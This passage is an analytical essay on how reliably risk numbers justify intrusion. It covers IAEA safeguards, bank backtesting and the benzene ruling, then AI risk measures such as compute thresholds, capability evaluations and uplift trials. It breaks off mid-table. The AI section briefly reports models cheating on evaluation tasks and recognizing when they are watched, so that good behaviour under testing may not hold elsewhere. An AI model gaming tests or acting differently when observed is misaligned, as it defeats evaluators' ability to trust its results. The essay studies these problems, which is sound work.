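This falls below 10% when n is 87 and below 5% when n is 105. The country could instead take 40 grams from every canister, leaving each only 2% short. A quick measurement might miss that, so inspectors also send samples to laboratories whose methods have an uncertainty of 0.1–1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspectors need to remeasure less often if they can use seals and cameras to show that nobody has opened a canister.

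### Material unaccounted for

Sampling is harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The plutonium moves through the plant's tanks and pipes as a liquid, so there are no canisters to count. The operator keeps accounts, and the agency audits them:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result would be zero if nothing were missing and every measurement were perfect, but in practice it is seldom zero. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists innocent causes that include powder stuck in the equipment, scrap that is hard to measure, and incompetence. Theft and diversion have the same effect on the accounts.

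Suppose that a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and that its accounts have a standard error of 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only if the accounts are short by at least 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

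(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

If the country took exactly 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing. The presence or absence of an alarm would therefore be almost useless as evidence of whether the country had diverted enough material for one bomb. To meet the 95% goal for 8 kg, the plant would have to cut its error from 1% to about 0.03%.

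In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that safeguards at large plutonium plants were failing to meet the IAEA's own detection goals. He estimated that the smallest plutonium loss inspectors could reliably detect at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant was 246 kg a year. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by the agency's goals, partly because they also encouraged governments to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by people working inside the plants.

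The agency had already acknowledged that it could not meet the goal and had adopted a looser one based on what its instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that this lowered the standard to fit the safeguards. The looser goal accurately reflected the instruments' limits, but meeting it could not show that the plants were safe from diversion.

Accepting more false alarms would not help much at the plant in the example. If inspectors accepted a 20% false alarm rate, their chance of detecting an 8 kg diversion would rise only to 23%. Lyman has argued that the public would now tolerate more false alarms, as it does at airports, but operators might start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

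More frequent accounting is more promising. The plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week, so a 1% error is only 1.5 kg, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But cleaning out and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that did this every week would have no time to operate. Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdown by estimating how much plutonium is inside the equipment while it runs. This method is weaker against slow diversion, since a country that took 150 grams a week would have 8 kg within about a year. If the same instrument were wrong by 1% in the same direction every week, its errors would still add up to 80 kg over a year.

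The agency also seals plutonium tanks and keeps cameras at spent-fuel pools, but a reprocessing plant has too many pipes and valves for inspectors to cover them all.

An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England showed how slowly even an advanced accounting system could detect a loss. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. The operator's safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, though still before anyone responsible for safety noticed the problem. Lyman found no indication that inspectors from Euratom, the European agency with the same one-month goal, had detected it sooner.

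Resolving a discrepancy can take even longer. By 1994 a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator said the plutonium was stuck in the equipment, but its measurements of this residue were uncertain by about 15%, or 10 kg, so the agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open. After a campaign group publicized the discrepancy, the operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

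### The dispute over 8 kg

The significant quantity may be too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and the US government has acknowledged that 4 kg can be enough. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) estimated that a small but still devastating bomb needed only 1–3 kg. The report, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, proposed lowering the threshold to 1 kg. Cochran and Paine also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, because a country could recover much of that material.

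IAEA spokesman David Kyd admitted in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he told *The Wall Street Journal*. He said the agency's $68 million in annual inspection spending could easily double if it had to account for smaller losses. In its formal reply, the agency said that repeated reviews had considered the mass and type of material, access to weapons technology, and the cost of safeguards, and had found too little reason for a change. It added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size.

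Other experts disagreed about the right number. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, favoured 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake", because it was not clear that terrorists could build a bomb with so little. An executive at a reprocessing company suspected that the real aim was to shut down her industry.

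The cost argument has some merit. With a threshold of 1 kg, emptying a single canister in the earlier example would count as a diversion, so inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 canisters to have a 90% chance of detecting it. At the large reprocessing plant, the lower threshold would make little practical difference, because inspectors there cannot reliably detect even the loss of 8 kg.

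Cochran and Paine seem right about the physics. In its reply, the agency combined the question of how much plutonium is dangerous with the separate question of how much inspection its members will pay for, when it could have published an answer to each.

### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and the agency regularly inspected the nuclear material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a secret weapons program at sites Iraq had not declared. The agency's quantities and probabilities had applied only to declared material. Suppose that inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion from declared sites, but that only one in five countries seeking a bomb would use those sites. The overall chance of detection is:

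0.2 × 0.95 = 19%

Even perfect accounting at declared sites would raise this only to 20%.

The agency's working habits had made the gap worse. Roger Richter, a former inspector, told a US Senate committee in 1981 that inspectors had to prepare themselves mentally to ignore signs of secret activity next to the reactors they were inspecting. Member governments had given the agency little encouragement to look further.

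In 1992 the agency's governing board confirmed that inspectors could request access to undeclared sites. They soon requested it in North Korea, where the agency's samples had shown that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them in.

In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It requires a government to report on its nuclear activities from uranium mines to waste disposal. It also gives inspectors short-notice access to suspect sites and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, greater authority to investigate undeclared activities. The IAEA reports that 136 countries had a protocol in force by about 2021.

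The protocol dealt with the right problem, but its results are harder to express as a number. Inspectors can calculate their chance of finding four empty canisters among 200, but they have no list of secret plants to sample. The agency instead reports whether it has found any "indications" of undeclared material or activities. A report of no indications is more reassuring the more thoroughly the agency has looked. Lyman notes that the agency's own director of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site.

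### From uniform criteria to state-level judgment

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA developed Safeguards Criteria that set the same inspection effort for the same type of plant and material in every country. The agency assumed that any country might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Under the later state-level approach, it considers each country as a whole. Analysts work out the routes the country could take to obtain material for a bomb, and the agency concentrates inspections on the most important steps. If it has found no sign of undeclared activity in a country with an Additional Protocol, it may inspect some declared plants less.

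Kuperman and colleagues think this reduction is risky because it assumes that the agency can find any secret plant in the country and that nobody will send diverted material abroad for processing.

Other critics feared unequal treatment. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) set off a dispute on the agency's board. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russia in particular questioned whether information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective, and some other countries shared its concerns about the approach. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that the agency cannot independently verify intelligence. The agency can use it to ask questions but needs further evidence before acting.

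The IAEA (2014) answered that it was working within its existing legal powers. According to its glossary, the analysis considers only six country-specific factors, including technical capabilities and cooperation with inspectors, and involves no judgment about intentions. The approach also keeps numerical targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity.

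A uniform rule can waste effort on plants that pose little danger, so it is sensible to concentrate inspections where they matter most. But cooperation is hard to score objectively, and each country's plan is an internal agency document. Other governments therefore cannot easily check whether the agency treats two similar countries alike, as they could when both had to meet the same criteria.

### Why countries let inspectors in

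Countries accept safeguards by joining a treaty, and they decide separately whether to sign an Additional Protocol. In return, each gets some assurance about its neighbours. The exchange is not fully reciprocal, because the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions about those five cover only selected facilities.

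Confidentiality matters because inspectors see commercially valuable equipment, and even an innocent government has a reason to resist inspection if it expects its secrets to leak. In 2004 Brazil hid much of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, and it reached an agreement with the IAEA on access later that year. Iranian officials have gone further and accused the agency of serving their enemies.

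Published quantities and time goals let governments see in advance what inspectors are trying to detect. The IAEA can also report that it did not meet these goals without accusing a government of diverting nuclear material. For two years in the early 1980s, the agency reported that it could not rule out diversion from a reactor in Pakistan, while taking care not to imply that any had happened. Pakistan then allowed it to install more equipment.

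Safeguards work best in countries that want them to work. The team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho called "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in their success. Lyman concludes that even the most sophisticated system would probably fail in a country that was trying to defeat it.

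## What separated reliable risk measures from unreliable ones

The seven cases differ in where the risk number came from, whether it measured the harm, whether the intrusion reduced that harm, and whether the reduction justified the burden. They also differ in who was subjected to the intrusion and how long it took to correct mistakes.

| Case | Source of the number | What it measured | Did the intrusion reduce the harm? | Was it worth it? | Who bore it | Correction |
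|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenic quotas and sterilization | A campaigner's survey of institutions; Army tests | Confinement and schooling, as stand-ins for heredity | No evidence that it did | No | Would-be immigrants and inmates | 13 months to a sound criticism; 41 years from the 1924 act to the end of the quotas |
| Sex-offender registries | A counsellor's unsupported estimate | Nothing that anyone can trace | Mixed findings, with no significant effect overall | Perhaps for police-only lists | Convicted people of every risk level | 29 years to the tracing of the figure; registries remain |
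| Polygraph screening | Studies of mock crimes and police cases | Bodily agitation, as a stand-in for lying | Some admissions; deterrence unmeasured | Not for mass screening | Employees whom nobody suspected | 4 years to the scientific review; 7 to the large cut |
| NSA telephone records | The agencies' own list of successes | Cases to which surveillance "contributed" | No concrete difference found in cases threatening the US | No, according to most of the reviewing board | Nearly all customers of certain companies | 4 months for the count; 2 years for bulk collection |
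| Dutch welfare scoring | Secret indicators (SyRI); past investigations (Smart Check) | Resemblance to suspicious cases | Little or no sign of it | Not as practised | Welfare claimants | Over 5 years for SyRI; months for Smart Check's pilot |
| Reactor inspection | Engineers' calculations from failure rates | Modelled accident frequency | Inspectors find faults, but missed a serious one | Generally yes | Plant operators | Just over 3 years for the 1975 study |
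| IAEA inspection | Expert advice and agreement among governments | Missing declared material | Yes for countable items; weakly at large plants | Generally yes | Governments that had joined a treaty | 6 years from the Iraqi discovery to wider powers |

Of the seven cases, reactor and nuclear-material inspections had the most reliable risk measures. Engineers can take a pump apart or weigh a canister, but nobody can inspect a person's future conduct. The companies and governments under inspection also had their own experts to challenge the numbers, while Carrie Buck and the welfare claimants in Capelle had far fewer means of doing so. Both differences probably made the measures more reliable, though seven selected cases cannot show how much each mattered.

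Finding an error was often much quicker than changing the policy. Jennings published his criticism before Congress passed the quotas, and the NSA's count was discredited well before bulk collection ended.

### Ten standards

The failures in these cases, and a few successes, suggest ten standards for a risk number that is supposed to justify intrusion:

1. The source is traceable. Courts repeated the 80% reoffending rate for years before anyone followed it back to a magazine article that cited no study.
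2. The event, period and population are clear. Police arrested 8% of one group of released sex offenders for a new sex crime and 67% for a crime of any kind.
3. The base rate accompanies the number. With 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a polygraph that catches eight of them also fails about 1,600 loyal people.
4. Someone has tested the measure on new data. Smart Check seemed fair in internal tests, but in the live pilot its bias appeared to run the other way.
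5. The uncertainty is public and realistic. The Reactor Safety Study published an uncertainty range, but its reviewers found that it greatly understated the doubt.
6. Someone with no stake in the answer has recalculated it. PCLOB did this for the NSA's claimed successes.
7. Separate evidence shows that the intrusion works. Even if Laughlin's ratios were right, the 1890 quotas would have admitted about as many "defectives" as before.
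8. The response is graded to the number. The NRC adds more inspection as the estimated risk rises, whereas Alaska published the details of every registrant.
9. Those affected can contest the result. Nobody had to tell a Dutch claimant that SyRI had produced a risk report on her.
10. The measure has an expiry date. Section 215 was due to lapse in June 2015, which forced Congress to reconsider it. The national-origins quotas had no such date and lasted until 1965.

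Seven of these apply to any use of a risk number: a traceable source, a clear definition, published uncertainty, independent recalculation, evidence that the intrusion works, a graded response and an expiry date. A government deciding only how many inspectors to hire needs all seven, though it can accept rougher evidence than a court deciding whether to detain someone.

When officials use a number to single out a person, they must know the base rate, test the measure on new data and give the person a way to contest the result. Without the base rate, they cannot tell how likely a flag is to be correct. If every plant gets the same inspection, there are no flags to interpret.

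Ideally, risk estimates for facilities would also be tested on new data, but meltdowns are too rare to allow it. The NRC can still use an untested probability to allocate inspections, but no one should lose a job because of an equally untested score.

A chance to reply matters most for individuals because they often know something their file leaves out, such as why their bank balance suddenly rose. Companies also benefit from appeals, but they usually have lawyers and regular contact with the regulator.

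### Why officials turn to numbers

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that strict numerical rules are a response to distrust rather than to strong evidence. Professions with secure authority can rely on their own judgment, while weaker ones need to show that they are following rules.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that the project's benefits exceeded its costs. Congressional committees wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at the figures. But electricity companies and railroads, which objected to competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to the hearings, who made the Corps explain its sampling, its freight forecasts and its assumptions about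 interest rates.

The Corps also fought another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam on California's Kings River. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or flood control. The two agencies calculated these benefits differently and got contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade and encouraged the government to adopt uniform methods.

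If Porter is right, an agency's use of a number may show only that the agency had to defend itself. The Corps had to spell out its methods because it had rich, expert opponents. That is a reason to give critics access to the data, especially when the people affected cannot afford experts. Porter's explanation fits the NSA, which produced its count while under attack, better than it fits the eugenic quotas, for which Albert Johnson already had the votes.

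Rules can also stop experts from explaining what a number leaves out. Porter notes that company accounts can be legal but thoroughly misleading, yet regulators pressed American accountants to give standard figures instead of opinions. A risk score needs a warning beside it, written by someone who knows how the calculation can go wrong.

### Unwarranted certainty

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) examines how officials and researchers overstate what their numbers can show. His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them less believable. He also criticizes "wishful extrapolation", which means applying a result to new circumstances without good grounds. Using polygraph studies of specific incidents to defend general screening is an example.

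In the mid-1990s, two research institutes estimated the cost of reducing American cocaine consumption by 1%. RAND estimated $783 million for controlling supply in the producing countries and $34 million for treating users. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated a few tens of millions for disrupting supply near its source. Supporters of treatment cited the RAND study in Congress, and supporters of interdiction cited the Institute's.

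A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski concluded that neither study was a persuasive basis for policy. RAND's main conclusion could change under other plausible assumptions. The defense institute had attributed every unexpected movement in cocaine prices to interdiction, although other factors also affect prices.

Manski recommends reporting a range and showing how it depends on the assumptions. He and Daniel Nagin did this for young offenders in Utah, asking whether confinement or treatment outside an institution led to less reoffending. With no assumption about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges gave each offender the sentence least likely to lead to reoffending, the results suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending. If judges confined the higher-risk offenders, the results suggested that confining everyone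 would reduce it. A court that saw only one of these results would not know that it depended on an assumption about how judges chose sentences.

The Bank of England has published inflation forecasts with probability ranges since 1996, and British departments must give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. Some economists still argue that officials cannot use a range. Manski quotes his colleague Jerry Hausman: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) finds that several defences of false certainty have merit only in limited contexts.

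Officials sometimes need a yes or no answer. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which concerns the European Food Safety Authority, describes a practical way to provide one. Officials can decide in advance how certain they must be before they call something safe, and scientists can then say whether the evidence meets that level. This separates the scientific estimate from the political choice of a threshold.

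### Goodhart's law

A sound measure can also become unreliable once an authority acts on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that becomes a target. Those affected change whatever the authority counts, and this may not change the underlying danger.

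Porter describes this process in taxation, where accountants find loopholes, the tax authority writes more detailed rules, and the accountants look for loopholes in the new rules. Nuclear operators have a similar incentive to argue that a fault was isolated.

Secrecy makes a measure harder to game, but it also prevents outside checks, as it did with SyRI. Authorities can also keep some checks regardless of the number, as the NRC does by inspecting even plants rated green, or choose a measure that is hard to manipulate.

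### The Basel backtest

Bank supervisors designed such a measure in the 1990s. Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must fund part of their business with capital, meaning money from their owners that can absorb losses. Supervisors let some of these banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Since capital is expensive, a bank has a reason to underestimate its risk.

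The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, dealt with this in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A backtest compares earlier forecasts with what later happened. It works as follows:

1. Each day, the bank's model estimates a loss that should be exceeded on only 1 day in 100.
2. The bank compares this estimate with the day's result. A larger loss is an "exception".
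3. The bank counts the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, or about a year.
4. The supervisor responds according to the count.

An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but luck will move the count up or down. If each day is independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

[250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

The Committee divided the possible counts into three zones. The probabilities below follow from its published tables, and the multipliers, which scale the capital requirement, come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

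| Zone | Exceptions | Accurate model (covers 99% of days) | Model covers 98% | Model covers 97% | Model covers 95% | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% | 2.00 |

No single threshold would work well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and accept 44% of those that covered only 98% of days. If they rejected only models with ten or more, they would accept 78% of those that covered 97% of days. The Committee therefore chose a middle zone in which supervisors ask further questions.

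Under the 1996 framework, a bank in this zone must show that its model is sound or accept a higher capital requirement. It might show, for example, that an unusual burst of market volatility caused the exceptions. The supervisor should not penalize a bank for bad luck alone. Ten exceptions raise the requirement almost automatically, because an accurate model would produce that many only about once in 3,000 to 4,000 years.

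The size of the increase is also meant to correct the model's shortfall. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the loss estimate must rise by about 13% to restore 99% coverage. Raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 increases the requirement by about 13%.

This removes most of the reward for understating risk. Suppose a bank's estimate is 19% too low, so that it covers losses on only 97% of days if daily returns follow a bell curve. Without the backtest, the bank would hold 19% less capital than a bank with an accurate estimate. With the backtest, the higher multipliers would reduce that shortfall to about 3.5%, averaged over the possible exception counts. Overstating risk doesn't help the bank either, because a higher estimate directly increases its capital requirement.

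The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's later *Internal models approach* closes some other gaps. It counts a day with missing results as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by losing data. A bank must explain every exception in writing. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must use the regulator's standard method instead of its own model.

The bank both makes the forecasts and counts the errors, so the method doesn't fully meet the standard that someone with no stake should recalculate the results. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires the unit that runs the backtest to be independent of the traders. More importantly, market prices determine each day's result, so the bank's modellers cannot choose it. Errors in the measure can therefore trigger supervision before anyone proves misconduct or the bank fails.

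The basic count treats a loss just above the estimate the same as one ten times as large, although the 1996 framework tells supervisors to worry more about the larger loss. It also assumes that the days are independent, but a single market crisis can cause many exceptions. Several large banks recorded far more than ten exceptions in the crisis of 2007–08, which made their models' failure obvious only after the losses had begun.

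Supervisors could not backtest forecasts of rare disasters such as meltdowns. They could test forecasts of smaller, more common events, such as pump failures, but would still need a reason to believe that the results were evidence about the risk of a disaster.

### The Benzene case

Demanding good evidence can also lead to deaths if people remain exposed to a danger while researchers study it. This problem arose in American law over benzene, an industrial solvent that causes leukemia. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

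The evidence of cancer came mainly from much higher exposures. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest limit it considered feasible, without estimating how many workers would fall ill at 10 parts per million. A federal appeals court overturned the limit, holding that OSHA had no power to pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs", according to the opinion reproduced on FindLaw.

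In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that OSHA's exposure limit was invalid, but the majority disagreed on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that OSHA must first find a "significant risk" at existing exposure levels. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapour significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them.

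The Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* summarizes Justice Lewis Powell's concurring view that OSHA should also show a reasonable relation between costs and benefits. Justice William Rehnquist, who also concurred, thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent joined by three other justices, accused the plurality of ignoring the law's plain meaning and making workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Leukemia can take years to appear, so the best evidence about low exposures might be the deaths the limit was meant to prevent. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law-review comment, called the decision a major setback for the agency. OSHA did not adopt the limit of 1 part per million again until 1987.

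The harm from such a delay depends on the risk that OSHA had not estimated. Suppose a working life of 45 years at 100 parts per million causes 50 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. If risk is proportional to exposure, 10 parts per million causes 5 deaths per 1,000 and 1 part per million causes 0.5. For 10,000 workers exposed at the old limit of 10 parts per million, lowering the limit to 1 would prevent 45 deaths over 45 years, or about one a year. A seven-year delay would then lead to about seven deaths, or to none if exposures below 20 parts per million were harmless.

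Defenders of the ruling can reply that it did not require OSHA to know which assumption was correct. Stevens wrote that the agency could use cautious assumptions and need not calculate the exact probability of harm. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests at lower exposures to check whether its limit was right. OSHA could have defended a rough estimate like the one above, with a range from zero to 5 deaths per 1,000, and its critics could have tested it.

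Other cases suggest that the demand was manageable. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which the agency had supported with studies relating exposure to lung disease. The Court also held that the law did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. In 1985 OSHA found too little evidence that workers in cottonseed oil mills faced a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the medical experts unanimously recommended medical surveillance of these workers, partly to collect the evidence needed to measure the risk.

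Marshall's objection is still a strong argument against requiring all ten standards before a government acts. The Court was only partly responsible for the seven-year delay, since OSHA could have attempted an estimate in 1978 and moved faster afterwards, but some workers may have died because of the wait. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how intrusive the measure is. A temporary exposure limit costs employers money but does not accuse anyone, so regulators can defend one with a wide range of estimates if they set a date for reviewing it.

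The case for acting early is weaker when a policy singles out people. Officials can describe almost any danger as too urgent to wait for proof, and sterilization cannot be undone when better evidence arrives. Even collecting evidence can be intrusive. A medical examination may help set a safe exposure limit, but the worker can lose a job if the employer sees the result, so a surveillance program needs rules on who may use its findings and for what purpose.

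## How well AI risk is measured

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the numbers offered for AI risk instead describe how much computing went into a model, how it scored on a test, how much it helps a person, how many mishaps people have reported, or what experts expect. Some are measurements that anyone with access could repeat, while others are guesses.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, arrange the main options in a chain. The computing used to train a model is a rough stand-in for what the model can do, and what it can do is a rough stand-in for the risk. The quantities closest to the harm are the hardest to measure. Developers and regulators can set a threshold at any of three points:

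| Threshold | Example | How measurable | Best use, according to Koessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^25 operations in training | Easily, even before training | A first filter for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | The model can guide someone through making a biological weapon | With difficulty | The trigger for added safeguards |
| Risk | The chance of a given loss must not rise by more than a set amount | Not yet reliably | A help in setting capability thresholds |

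### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. A common approximation for language models is:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable values) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. This is just below 10^25, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

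Compute is clearly defined, and developers can count it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be measured reliably but notes that it may be a poor proxy for risk, and finds that researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds at all. Regulators, however, rely on companies' self-reported figures, which no regulator has an independent technical means of checking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

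Compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that the early rules focused on pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the computing a model uses while answering have since become more important. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the US threshold covers computing used while answering. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers.

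A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because one set to cover a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the value.

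A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold to decide which developers to question first, but not to show that a model above it is dangerous or that one below it is safe. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium may be too high, but it is at least close to the amount needed for a bomb, whereas no number of computing operations has that kind of physical connection to a harm.

### Capability evaluations and time horizons

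A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or correcting a laboratory protocol, and scores the results. Success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluators may allow fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than later users will have, and that small changes in the wording of a task can change the score.

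The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries once will probably record a failure. But an attacker who tries 50 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

Tests can mislead in the other direction too, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it was very difficult to ensure that results meant much outside the settings tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly recognize when people are watching them. This is a particular problem for tests of conduct, since a model that behaves well when watched may not do so at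 other times. Mallen still thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models, when they cheat, are not pursuing a goal far beyond the task at hand.

Rushed testing weakens the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

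METR, another nonprofit evaluator, converts scores into a length of time. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve to the model's success rate:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^s]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If s is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at least four times in five only on tasks that take a person two and a half hours or less, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with ten hours of work.

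METR's 2026 results put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting a cheated run as a failure gives the lowest value, and counting it as a success gives the highest, which is about 24 times as large. A larger sample would not close the gap, because the gap comes from how success is defined, much as a reoffending rate depends on which event counts as reoffending. The two higher values probably also depend on extending the curve beyond the tasks that METR could test well.

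How cheating should be scored depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants finished work should count it as failure. Someone worried about hacking might learn more from the cheating than from the honest runs, since getting around a test's rules is a relevant skill. Time horizons are useful for tracking progress if METR scores every model the same way, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to be harmed.

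### Trials with people

A human uplift trial measures how much AI adds to what people can already do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model and compare their success. The NSA's count of 54 plots lacked this kind of counterfactual comparison.

One such trial, reported in 2026, gave 153 novices biology laboratory tasks. On its main outcome, 5.2% of those who could use AI models from mid-2025 succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who could not. These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

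With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6. AI could have nearly doubled the success rate and still produced this result by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

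The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, although a model's high score on written biology questions might suggest that it could. But the lack of a significant difference in this sample does not prove that AI gives no help, and the results do not cover trained biologists or later models. Trials like this take months, so the models in them are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

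### From a benchmark score to a ransomware loss

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. Suppose two models have the same hacking score, but one is available to anyone and the other only to 50 vetted security firms. Their expected harm differs enormously. Expected harm also depends on how many people want to attack, how often they try, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack does.

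Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to put these factors together. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and calculated for each:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step, such as getting into the network, running malicious software and gaining wider access. The model assumes that failure at any step ends the attack. This method resembles the event trees used in reactor safety, but engineers can count how often pumps fail, while failed attacks are harder to count because attackers seldom report them.

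The best-documented of the nine models concerns ransomware against small businesses. A criminal group of middling skill breaks in through a program exposed to the internet, steals and encrypts the victim's data, and demands money. The estimate needs five kinds of input:

| Input | Where it comes from | Role of judgment |
|---|---|---|
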